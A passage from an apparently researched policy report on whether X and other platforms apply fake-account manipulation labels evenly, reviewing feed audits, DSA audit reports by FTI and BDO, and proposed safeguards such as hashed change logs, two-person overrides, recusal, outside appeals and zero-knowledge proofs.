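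Across all personas, changing the profile made almost no difference. Within single personas, statistically significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce, so perhaps half of them were due to chance. This design would be hard to use on manipulation labels because the agents never posted, so X had little to label.

A before-and-after comparison uses a date on which the owner's position changed. For Musk, such dates include his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, his endorsement of Trump in July 2024, and his post of 20 December 2024 that only the far-right party AfD could save Germany. Suppose a platform's suspension rate for fake accounts supporting a party drops from 85% to 60% after its owner endorses the party. Over the same months, the rate for fake accounts supporting other parties drops from 86% to 80%. Something else evidently made enforcement laxer for everyone,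 so only 19 of the 25 points need an explanation specific to that party.

Even then, bias may not be the explanation, because an owner's announcement also changes who uses the platform and how. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that contentious accounts got much more engagement after the purchase, and that their increase was larger than that of ordinary users. The paper attributes this mainly to an influx of sympathetic users attracted by Musk's promises, but accepts that the algorithm might have contributed.

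A well-chosen comparison can sometimes rule out such explanations. The best-known measurement of the reported boost to Musk's posts in February 2023 tracked only his own account. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) added President Biden's account as a benchmark. From 13 to 16 February, the running average of Musk's impressions rose to four standard deviations above its level in the first week of the month, while Biden's had no similar rise. Musk's posts got more likes and replies, but viewers were no more likely than before to respond to a post they saw. If his posts had become more interesting, viewers should have been more likely to respond.

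### What audits of feeds have found

Several recent audits have measured political skew, almost entirely in what platforms show users. On X, the usual method is to compare the algorithmic "For You" feed with the "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, traditionally in chronological order.

The best evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned American users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Of these, 4,965 completed the study, and several hundred ran a browser extension that recorded what each feed showed them. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%, and posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. People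 who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activists they had found through it.

Morosini and colleagues found a similar tilt when their 1,120 agents used X for 24 days, starting with the 2024 election. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas. It didn't significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall and showed fewer of them to right-leaning personas.

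For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) had two test accounts follow 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties, and saved the accounts' feeds every half hour through January 2025. AfD politicians wrote 15.2% of all the politicians' posts but 37.9% of those in the algorithmic feed. The Social Democrats, who led the government, wrote 12.5% of the posts but 1% of those in the feed. Popularity explains part of this, since AfD posts drew more likes, and engagement with them in January was about double its level before Musk endorsed the party. After allowing for engagement, AfD posts still appeared more often than expected, but so did those of BSW, a left-wing populist party that Musk hadn't endorsed, and by a larger margin. The model explained only 7% of the variation in appearances, so other causes could account for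 most of it.

TikTok leaned the same way while its Chinese parent still controlled it. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with test accounts placed in New York, Texas and Georgia. They trained the accounts on Democratic or Republican videos and found that TikTok's recommendations favoured Republican content in all three states. One of the researchers, Talal Rahwan, told PsyPost that popularity and engagement couldn't explain the bias. Most of the bias came from videos attacking the other party.

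These results make a skew plausible but leave its cause unclear. Twitter's ranking already favoured right-leaning politicians before Musk arrived. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the causes using feeds that 806 Americans supplied in February 2023. It matched 188 right-leaning participants to 188 similar left-leaning ones and found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility from the algorithm. The gain disappeared after controlling for verification, how agitating the accounts' posts were, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted them. Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones.

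Musk's attention had the largest positive effect, and it went disproportionately to right-leaning accounts. He had interacted with 99 of them, against about 48 expected by chance, and with 28 of the left-leaning accounts, against about 55. Whether to adjust for his attention therefore depends on the question. Adjusting is sensible if an investigator wants to know whether the algorithm penalises a political view as such. If they want to know whether the owner biases the platform, adjusting removes part of the effect they are looking for. Likewise, an investigator studying manipulation labels shouldn't adjust for the number of complaints against an account if the owner's posts prompted them.

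*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), the study that collected those feeds, found that Twitter amplified Musk's own account far more than any other. In the matched sample, he appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. X also showed his posts more often than any other author's to the two German test accounts, which followed only German politicians.

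None of these audits can show whether X labels accounts evenly. Biased labels could cause part of the skew in a feed, but outsiders can't separate their effect from that of ordinary ranking. A platform could also rank posts neutrally and still leave one side's fake accounts alone.

### Manipulation labels themselves

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a platform applies manipulation labels evenly to different political sides. The closest work comes from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which bought fake engagement in 2019 and several times since, and so knows which accounts are fake. In the latest round, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) identified 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered likes, comments, shares and followers on seven platforms in autumn 2025. Five weeks after the purchases, the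 Russian network VKontakte had removed 96% of the identified accounts on its platform, X 82%, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%.

X evidently detects commercial fakes well without relying on reports, since it removed only 2.5% of the accounts the researchers reported. But the researchers bought engagement only for non-political posts, to avoid interfering in real debates, so the figures measure how many fakes a platform catches, not whether that depends on whom the fakes support.

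However, the accounts also served other customers. On X, some reposted attacks on the Democratic Party and the DSA, and on Bluesky, some followed accounts critical of Trump. Researchers could sort the accounts on each platform by the politics of what else they promoted and compare how many survived, without buying any political likes. They would need about 275 accounts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that X removed 82% of one side's fake accounts and 72% of the other's, and more if the accounts came from only a few sellers.

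## Reading and running an independent audit

Outsiders can compare which accounts a platform suspended, but an auditor inside the company can also see the scores, the thresholds and who gave an order. Article 37 of the DSA requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. X has published two of these audits. To judge whether X enforces its rules objectively, the auditor in the more recent one asked the company and read its policy pages.

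### Who hires the auditor, and what the conclusions mean

The platform chooses and pays the firm that audits it. Under the DSA, the firm can't sell the platform other services on the same subjects in the twelve months before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result. But a platform that dislikes an auditor's findings can hire a different firm the next year.

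The auditor reaches a conclusion on each of the DSA's duties: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is a poor guide. In 2025, 19 of 21 published audits ended in a negative opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG (2026), itself a DSA auditor, found that only 6% of the individual conclusions were negative, down from 11% in 2024, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%.

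Some of the drop in negative conclusions is probably real improvement, because platforms had a year to fix what the first auditors criticised. But negative conclusions can also disappear when nothing has improved. Two of X's, both on systemic risk, disappeared after it hired an auditor that gave no view on the subject.

When a conclusion isn't positive, the auditor should recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to write an implementation report explaining how it will follow each recommendation or why it won't. It must publish the audit, the implementation report and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit. It can black out confidential passages, but the Commission and the national regulator get the full text.

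### A risk report that stayed secret

A platform's risk assessment can stay secret for a long time because the publication deadline depends on the audit. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission received X's first assessment on 14 September 2023. X's first auditor finished on 27 August 2024, so X could wait until late November 2024 to publish the assessment. That was more than fourteen months after the Commission received it, and a European Parliament election took place in between.

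A journalist asked the Commission for a copy of the report. The Commission refused without examining whether it could release the report. It presumed that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation, and later added that secrecy protected the independent audit. The Ombudsman called this maladministration and recommended that the Commission assess the report for disclosure, but the Commission didn't do so.

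In closing the case, the European Ombudsman (2026) rejected a general presumption of secrecy because the law requires platforms to publish these reports eventually. The Ombudsman added that scrutiny of very large platforms can't be treated as solely a private interest (The Brussels Times, *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to release anything, but journalists who request unpublished assessments can cite the decision.

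### The 2024 audit by FTI Consulting

FTI Consulting was X's first auditor. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen first-round audits and found that only X's had negative conclusions on systemic risk. Those conclusions concerned Article 34(2), on what a platform must consider when it assesses its risks, and Article 35(1), on reducing those risks. These provisions matter for manipulation labels because Article 34(2) requires platforms to analyse how fake accounts and automated abuse affect the risks.

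FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data influenced the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data-related risks but didn't produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a way to reduce risk, though leaving the posts up could also increase it. FTI couldn't verify that X's supporting documents existed, so it gave no conclusion on whether X had kept them.

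X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. Albert reports that X cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. That is a fair reason to postpone an expensive redesign. It is a poor reason not to write down how a recommender system affects elections, which X would have to do under almost any reading of the law. (X can't refuse the recommendations from the separate audit of its July 2026 action plan.)

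### The 2025 audit by BDO

X then hired BDO, a British member of an international accounting network. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers the ten months from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The two companies agreed the terms on 26 March 2025, seven months into that period, and the contract is confidential in the published report.

BDO considered 75 requirements and gave 51 of them a positive conclusion, with or without comments. Another 14 were not triggered during the ten-month period, so BDO looked only at X's procedures for them. One of these is the duty to explain the design, logic and testing of algorithms when a regulator asks. If BDO's account is complete, neither the Commission nor the Irish regulator invoked that duty during the period, though the Commission has other ways to request information.

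BDO gave no view on the remaining ten requirements because the Commission was investigating X over them. These included the risk assessment, the duty to reduce risks, researchers' access to public data, the advertising archive and deceptive design. BDO said it hadn't seen the Commission's reasons or criteria, so it couldn't identify every relevant risk or design suitable tests.

BDO's overall opinion was "Negative", but BDO wrote that it would have been "Positive with comments" without those ten gaps. X's previous auditor, FTI, had also given a negative overall opinion because of its negative conclusions. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would miss that FTI had examined X's handling of systemic risk and found failures, while BDO hadn't examined it.

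BDO made no recommendations, so X had nothing to carry out. X (2025) replied that the gaps were beyond its control and that it had controls in place for all ten requirements, but no independent party had tested those controls that year.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms. The group advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is already investigating. Albert found that in the 2024 round, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Daniel Holznagel, whom Albert cites, doubts that the law allows this.

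Under this practice, opening an investigation leaves the subjects that most need an auditor's opinion without one, possibly for years. The Commission's first case on X's handling of systemic risk has been open for about three years, and its newer one, over Grok, also involves Article 42, on reporting and auditing (eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). An auditor who applied the guidance broadly could therefore decline to check the accuracy figures that Article 42 requires for each language.

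### How BDO tested for even-handedness

Article 14(4) requires platforms to enforce their rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner. BDO did reach a conclusion on this article because it was not under investigation. The entry begins by defining that phrase as "Performed in accordance with X's policies." The definition probably came from X, which stated that it was responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks.

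BDO lists two steps. It first questioned someone at X, whose name or job is redacted, and "identified that X acted in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner". It then read X's rules page and part of the terms of service, and found language that supported this kind of enforcement. Its conclusion was "Positive", and it made no recommendations.

The definition is circular. If the factory owner in the earlier example rewrote the rules to forbid neighbours from agreeing when to post, suspending the forty residents would count as objective. BDO also lists no step that compares real suspensions with the policy, which applying this definition would require. If the owner had broken the written rule by suspending the residents and sparing the contractor's phones, the policy pages would have looked the same.

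BDO doesn't seem to have seen this as a priority. In its table of risks, it rated the inherent risk of breaching Article 14(4) as medium, and the risk that X would fail to publish its terms in every required language as high.

BDO came closest to testing manipulation decisions when it audited Article 17, which requires platforms to tell users why they have penalised them. The article exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam. BDO inspected X's handling of this content and some of the accounts involved, and confirmed that X had suspended the ones that broke the rules. A redaction hides how many accounts it inspected. BDO would also have needed a sample of accounts X had left alone to find any favouritism. A biased owner could exploit the exemption by classing a political campaign as commercial spam and claiming that the platform doesn't owe the participants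 an explanation.

In its eleven steps for Article 15, BDO checked that X's transparency report is easy to find, appears every year and contains various counts. None of the steps mentions the accuracy figures that the article requires. Under Article 42, BDO confirmed that X had published accuracy indicators for each official EU language, but its listed steps don't include recalculating any of them or checking them against real cases.

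Readers shouldn't treat X's published error rates as audited numbers. BDO may have done more than the steps it listed, since an appendix describes its substantive testing as "verifying the accuracy and completeness of transparency reports". But the same appendix refers readers to the lists of steps for details, and BDO's risk table shows no substantive testing for the figures by language.

Other entries also look careless. On Article 14(1), BDO concluded "Positive" and then wrote that X had "partially complied". It recorded no changes to the audited systems during the ten months, although in that time Musk announced he was working to fix Community Notes, and X told California it had merged several rules into a single authenticity policy. BDO may have meant only changes that affected its tests, but anyone investigating an owner's influence would want a list of changes.

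### The auditors' defence

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards developed over many decades, but DSA auditors have almost nothing comparable. The law doesn't say how thorough a risk assessment must be, or what makes enforcement "objective", so an auditor has to accept the platform's definition or invent one. Albert found that most auditors in 2024 stuck to procedure, checking whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a remedy. These checks have some value, because a company can't easily deny controls it has described in writing.

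Auditors also fear liability. If a firm declares that a platform complies and the Commission then fines the platform, someone may sue the firm or complain to its professional regulator. BDO accepts no responsibility for its report to anyone except X. Some EU audit regimes require companies to change auditors regularly, so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients.

These are good reasons for caution about systemic risk. They are much weaker for Article 14(4), which the Commission wasn't investigating in X's case. An auditor can pull a few hundred suspensions and compare each with the written rule without a new theory of objectivity, much as accountants check invoices.

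FTI also reached clear conclusions in the first year under the same uncertain law. A critical auditor does not always lose the client. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Only two of the nineteen platforms in the first round, X and AliExpress, changed auditors for the second.

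### The 2026 round

Platforms were due to publish their 2026 documents around the end of November, but Scott and Jahangir found on 1 December that some were still missing. X has published its risk assessment but apparently not its audit report, so it isn't yet clear who audited X this year or what they tested.

When the report appears, a reader should start with the entry for Article 14(4) and check whether it still defines objective enforcement as following X's policies, and whether any step involves real decisions. Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of these documents, so a researcher can compare how other platforms' auditors defined objective enforcement.

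From this round on, auditors must also cover the EU's code of conduct on disinformation (Compact, 2026). Companies that signed the code promised to act against fake accounts and bot networks, so the audits of Meta and TikTok may come closer to testing enforcement against manipulation. X, then called Twitter, left the code in May 2023, so its auditor has no such promises to check.

A platform can also influence an audit by deciding what counts as part of its service. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's first three risk assessments considered Grok, although X had built the chatbot into the platform. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving out integrated services at will. The same problem could arise with manipulation labels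 if a sister company such as xAI ran the model that scores accounts. X would have a weak case for excluding that model, because the DSA expressly covers related algorithmic systems, but X left out Grok even though its case for doing so was also weak.

### An audit that could find favouritism

The DSA already allows a better audit. Article 37 gives auditors the access they need, a company's directors can ask for a more thorough audit, and the Commission can appoint its own auditors during an investigation. The audit should test whether accounts that behave alike get the same treatment, regardless of who benefits.

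BDO describes three techniques for testing controls: asking people, watching a process and inspecting records. Financial auditors also use *reperformance*, repeating a procedure themselves and comparing the results. For manipulation labels, the auditor would run a sample of accounts through the system as it stood on the day of each decision, with that day's model, threshold, allowlist and prompt.

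The sample should come from all the accounts that the classifier scored above some low level, including those the platform left alone. Suppose the threshold for suspension was 0.8, but the platform suspended the residents' accounts, which scored about 0.6, and left the contractor's phones active at 0.9. Reperformance would expose both departures from the normal process.

This works only if the platform has kept its old settings and a copy of the data. If it hasn't, the auditor should say so in the report. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should run the whole sample twice. If two identical runs differ on 2% of decisions, a 2% mismatch with the platform's own records means little.

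Reperformance won't reveal that a model is slanted, because rerunning the model reproduces the slant. Outside reviewers should therefore judge part of the sample without knowing the model's score or the platform's decision.

The auditor should also examine every change made during the year to the rules, the moderators' guidelines, the thresholds, the allowlists and the prompts, and find out who requested each one and why. Suppose the auditor reruns the old and new versions of a prompt on a test set split evenly between the owner's critics and supporters. The new version flags 60 more accounts, and 52 of them belong to critics. Someone should read those 60 cases, though the result wouldn't prove intent, since the critics' accounts might fit the rule better.

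Many overrides are legitimate, such as when staff restore the account of an aid agency that the classifier mistook for a bot network. The auditor needs a list of every override, with the account, the reason, the person who ordered it and the person who carried it out. Reperformance can then be used to check the list. If it finds 40 decisions that don't match the system's output and the list explains 31, the other nine are unexplained.

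The auditor should ask staff privately about those nine, because an owner can give an order by phone, which leaves even less evidence than the one-line message in Chad Loder's case.

Cases that involve the owner's interests need a separate test. Before seeing any data, the auditor should list those interests from public sources. For X, the list would include Musk's companies and their competitors, politicians he has endorsed or attacked, governments his companies depend on, and issues such as data centres. The company should not get to approve the list, because the owner could then remove the most sensitive item.

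### How many decisions to check

Suppose an auditor draws 300 random decisions out of a million and finds no improper overrides. If a share *p* of all the decisions were improper, the chance of drawing none of them would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.00994, or about 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with nearly 10,000 improper overrides. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of the highest share compatible with a clean sample.) If the 300 were drawn from the 800 million suspensions X reported for 2024, a clean sample would be compatible with nearly 8 million improper overrides.

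A biased owner wouldn't need anything like that many. Suppose the owner ordered 50 overrides, all among the 2,000 decisions that touch the owner's interests. The chance of finding at least one depends far more on where the auditor looks than on how many decisions the auditor checks:

| Decisions checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 50 |
|---|---|
| 300 at random from the million | 1.5% |
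| 3,000 at random from the million | 14% |
| 58,000 at random from the million | 95% |
| 300 at random from the 2,000 sensitive ones | Over 99.9% |

With the last sample, the auditor would expect to find seven or eight of the overrides, which is enough to start asking who ordered them. Checking all 2,000 would be better, and feasible for a company of X's size.

The calculation assumes that the auditor's list of interests is complete. The list would miss an override made as a favour to a friend the auditor didn't know about, so the auditor should also check a random sample of all other decisions. The calculation also treats decisions as independent, but a platform may remove a whole network of accounts at once, so the auditor should sample networks first and then accounts within them.

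The auditor could publish most of the results without helping people who run fake accounts, because the figures readers would need don't reveal which signals the classifier uses. Those figures are how many decisions were checked, how many didn't match the system's output, how many overrides went for and against the owner's interests, and how many overrides the owner or a senior executive ordered.

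## Safeguards that bind the owner inside the company

An audit can find an improper override only months later, and only if somebody kept a record. A company can also adopt rules that apply on the day of the decision. These rules can't physically stop an owner who can dismiss everyone else involved, but they can force the owner to take extra steps to get around them, which gives other people a chance to notice.

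### A change log with a copy outside the company

A change log records every change to the early steps in producing a label: the written rule, the reviewers' guidelines, the threshold, the allowlist and a language model's prompt. For each change, the software saves the old and new versions, the time, the reason and who requested it. Engineers already do much of this for ordinary code. The extra protection comes from a copy held by a regulator, an auditor or a law firm.

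The copy of the log held outside the company needn't reveal what the log contains. A *hash function* turns any file into a short string called a fingerprint, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The company only has to send out the newest fingerprint each day, which is 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 system. Suppose a platform's owner, who also owns a factory, has an engineer lower the threshold for flagging posts about river pollution on Monday and delete the log entry on Friday. An auditor who later recalculates Monday's fingerprint from the company's log will find that it doesn't match the one held outside.

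The owner could tell the engineer not to log the change. But an auditor who reran old decisions with the logged settings would get different results. The owner could also stop sending fingerprints, but the outside holder would notice within a day.

The nearest real example is the public record of Grok's prompts, which xAI promised after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. Anyone can compare the versions, as The New York Times later did to measure Grok's political drift. Publishing the prompts didn't stop that drift, and xAI decides what it uploads. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI never said how someone had gained such broad access to the prompt without anyone noticing at first.

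### Two signatures for an override

An override happens when a person replaces the system's decision, for example by restoring a suspended account or adding an account to the allowlist. Under a two-person rule, the software won't carry out an override until someone from another department has approved it and written down why. Banks use similar rules for large payments.

This rule works well against a lone employee, such as the one xAI blamed for Grok's February 2025 edit. The software has to enforce it, because a written policy is easy to skip. Whoever edited Grok's prompt that May bypassed xAI's existing review process.

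Requiring two signatures works badly against the owner, who employs both signatories. About 80 people worked on the boost to Musk's posts in February 2023, and it still went live within a day. But a second signature would leave another witness and a written reason, which is more than the single line recorded in the case of Chad Loder, the activist whom Twitter suspended at Musk's request.

The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews some of Meta's decisions, concerned an Instagram user who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta was right to remove them, but it did so only after she complained through an irregular channel, to employees she knew. One person should be able to act on a threat like this immediately, with the second approval due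 within a day.

### Recusal when the owner has an interest

The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require its members to withdraw from any case in which they have a conflict of interest, much as a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its lawsuit. Conflicts include partisan public support for a party or candidate, so under this rule Musk couldn't sit on a case about accounts that support Trump. The rule doesn't apply to Meta's owner, and the Board generally doesn't publish the names of members who withdraw.

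When an investigation involves the owner's interests, an outside reviewer has to decide the case, because staff know what the owner wants even if the owner promises to stay out. The reviewer would keep a list of those interests, and the company would have to send over any investigated network of accounts that involved one of them, along with the login evidence. The reviewer would then decide whether to label the network, whom to name as its operator and what penalty to apply, and any announcement would disclose the owner's interest. The company would also have to send cases it wants to close without acting. Otherwise the owner could have staff drop an investigation into fake accounts that praise one of the owner's businesses.

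Musk's interests cover cars, rockets, AI and the politics of several countries, so a broad rule would send much of X's work to the reviewer. The rule should cover only manual overrides and networks that a team has investigated, not automated spam suspensions. Twitter's release before the 2022 midterms involved six networks, which a small panel could have handled.

X's August 2026 announcement about Chinese accounts and data centres is a good test, because xAI runs data centres and benefits if people distrust the opposition to them. X could have suspended the accounts at once but would have had to send the draft statement to the reviewer. The reviewer could have insisted that the statement begin by disclosing that X's parent company operates AI data centres and has an interest in this debate. The reviewer could also have insisted on other details that X left out, starting with how many people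 saw the posts. If the view counts were as low as outside checks suggest, publishing them would have given politicians much less reason to quote the figure of 200,000 accounts. The reviewer might also have concluded that the network was too small to announce separately and belonged in a periodic list.

No large platform appears to have adopted such a rule for its owner.

### The compliance officer required by Article 41

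Article 41 of the DSA requires every very large platform to have a compliance function separate from its operations. The head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and may warn that body about systemic risks or breaches of the law. The company can't remove the head without the body's approval. Compliance officers monitor whether the whole process meets the DSA, including the duty to enforce rules objectively, but they don't approve individual labels.

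X's auditor, BDO, gave X a positive conclusion on these requirements. It questioned staff and read documents, including the board's assessment that the head of compliance was suitable for the job. The steps it lists don't include checking whether the head had ever objected to a decision, or what happened afterwards.

At X, the management body is the board of the Irish subsidiary. Musk controls the companies that own the subsidiary, and an owner can normally replace a company's directors. A head of compliance who objected to an order from Musk would therefore rely for protection on people Musk could replace. EU banking law has a similar rule for removing a bank's head of risk, but it requires approval from the management body in its supervisory role, which usually means directors who don't run the bank. The DSA doesn't include that condition.

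Still, the position is useful to regulators. They know the head's name, and compliance officers are legally required to cooperate with them. They could ask the head once a year to list every instruction the owner gave about labels, and a false answer would be risky for the company. It would help more if platforms had to explain a head's dismissal to the regulator before it took effect, which the DSA doesn't require.

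### Protection for staff who report interference

Much of what the public knows about interference at platforms came from staff, some of whom made sacrifices to speak up. When Facebook dismissed Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who had reported fake political networks, she turned down about $64,000 in severance to avoid signing an agreement not to criticise the company, according to BuzzFeed News.

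The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires larger employers to provide a reporting channel and forbids retaliation, but it protects only reports about listed areas of EU law. Because the directive is older than the DSA, an employee who reported a slanted label might have to argue that it was a consumer protection or privacy matter. In 2024 the Commission opened an online channel through which staff of very large platforms can report DSA breaches anonymously.

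The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies and many of their subsidiaries when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. X's staff probably gained this protection when SpaceX, now X's parent, listed its shares in June 2026. A company might be committing fraud if it told investors it enforced its rules evenly while knowing it didn't, though a biased label alone isn't fraud. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, made a similar argument in 2022 when he told US regulators that the company had misled them and its shareholders about security and bots.

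An owner can still dismiss someone in breach of these laws and fight the case for years. Anonymity also offers little protection if only five people knew about an order. The change log could help. An employee could tell its outside holder that, for example, an entry for 3 March was missing, and an auditor could check that without anyone having to testify.

### Appeals to an outside body

When users contest a decision, the platform usually reviews it itself. eucrim reports that EU users have contested about 165 million moderation decisions this way and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Appeals can also go to outside bodies, the best known of which is Meta's Oversight Board.

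Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on an individual post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the Board's recommendations about Meta's rules within 60 days, but may reject them. Meta can also refuse the Board's requests for information, for instance on privacy or safety grounds, and the Board says in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that it never gets as much access as it would like.

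The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one per 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It overturned Meta in about 90% of its decisions in 2023, Social Media Today reports. Because the Board chooses its cases, that figure isn't an estimate of Meta's error rate. Of the 2024 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta has already admitted a mistake.

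The Oversight Board's influence on policy is also hard to measure. Meta says it has committed to implementing 80% of the Board's recommendations or exploring whether it can. The Board could confirm from published evidence that Meta had fully carried out 60 of 317 and partly carried out 47, together about a third.

The Board can hear almost no manipulation cases. Its bylaws exclude spam unless Meta decides otherwise, and users can appeal decisions about posts but not about suspended accounts. The bullseye case was its first on an account ban, and the Board could take it only because Meta had referred it. More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms, and many said Meta had banned them without explanation or by mistake.

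The DSA's dispute bodies have wider powers in one respect, since they can hear users' complaints about suspended accounts. National regulators certify these bodies under Article 21. The bodies must normally decide within 90 days, and users pay nothing or a nominal fee, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* by the Czech regulator, CTU. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

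Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) and *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, give figures for two of the busiest dispute settlement bodies, Appeals Centre Europe and the Berlin-based User Rights. Eder and Russo work for User Rights.

| | Appeals Centre Europe | User Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2025 |
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn, Pinterest |
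| Cases received | Over 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Outside its remit or incomplete | Nearly half | 4,281 |
| Decided against the platform | 59% of about 2,900 cases in which it saw the content | 84.4% of concluded cases, including many in which it didn't |
| Decided without seeing the content | 7,378 | 66% of rulings on restricted content |

Neither body covers X, and X told BDO that nothing had triggered its main duties under Article 21 in the ten months of the audit. Even where a body has jurisdiction, its ruling may change little. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' view in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's matched it in only about 13%.

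Suspended accounts are the weakest area. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about them but could examine the content in fewer than 150. It upheld the platform's decision in about two-thirds of those. In most of the complaints where it couldn't examine the content, the platform had sent nothing useful, so the centre ruled for the user by default without determining whether the account was fake.

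There is also a legal gap for manipulation labels. Article 21 covers decisions that a user's "information" is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. In a joint position paper, ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the dispute bodies accept that they can't hear cases of coordinated inauthentic behaviour that a platform judged on signals other than content, such as one person running many accounts to inflate engagement.

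That leaves platforms an excuse. The network says they have kept thousands of cases out by calling them "behaviour". One standard refusal cited "account integrity and authenticity" policies but gave no facts, and the network points out that Meta has no single policy of that name. The factory owner could have staff use the same words about forty residents who shared an article. The network wants regulators to require specific evidence for each refusal, which would be useful and take little effort.

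A court can bind a platform. *Shadowbanned on X* describes how Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher whose account X had restricted, won an explanation through the European small claims procedure. But the court ruled on X's duty to give reasons, not on whether a manipulation label was correct.

### Proving which model made a decision

A platform could publish its classifier and then run a different one. When Twitter released much of its recommendation code in March 2023, readers couldn't confirm that the company used that code, and Twitter had left out parts that it said would help people manipulate the platform.

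A *zero-knowledge proof* addresses both problems. The company publishes a fingerprint of its model and, for each decision, a small file showing that the model with that fingerprint produced the score behind it. The company makes the file by turning the model's arithmetic into a long list of equations. A checker combines the equations using random multipliers, so if even one is false, the combined result is almost certainly wrong too. The checker never sees the model's internal numbers or the account's login records.

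The proof shows only that the model computed the score. It can't show whether reviewers marked the owner's critics as fake in the training data, or whether someone altered the account data before the model read it. It also doesn't cover what happens after scoring. The contractor's forty phones could score 0.9, with a valid proof, and stay online because they were on the allowlist. The company could extend the proof to cover the threshold and the allowlist, but no proof can show why investigators opened one case and ignored another.

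The other obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could produce a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, while the run itself takes seconds at most. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 800 million suspensions X reported for 2024 would take 200 million hours, or about 23,000 machines working all year. Newer systems are faster, and many classifiers are much smaller, but proving every decision would still take a lot of computing time.

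Proving only a sample of the scores would make this practical. Each day the company could publish one fingerprint covering all its scores, and an outsider would then choose 300 for the company to prove. At the same speed, that would take one machine about three days. Because the company has to commit to the scores before it knows which ones the outsider will pick, it can't change them afterwards.

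Some newer chips offer an alternative that takes less computation, in which the chip signs a statement of what software it is running. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. But researchers with physical access to the machines have broken similar protections, and a platform's owner has that access.

### Delay, secrecy and repeal

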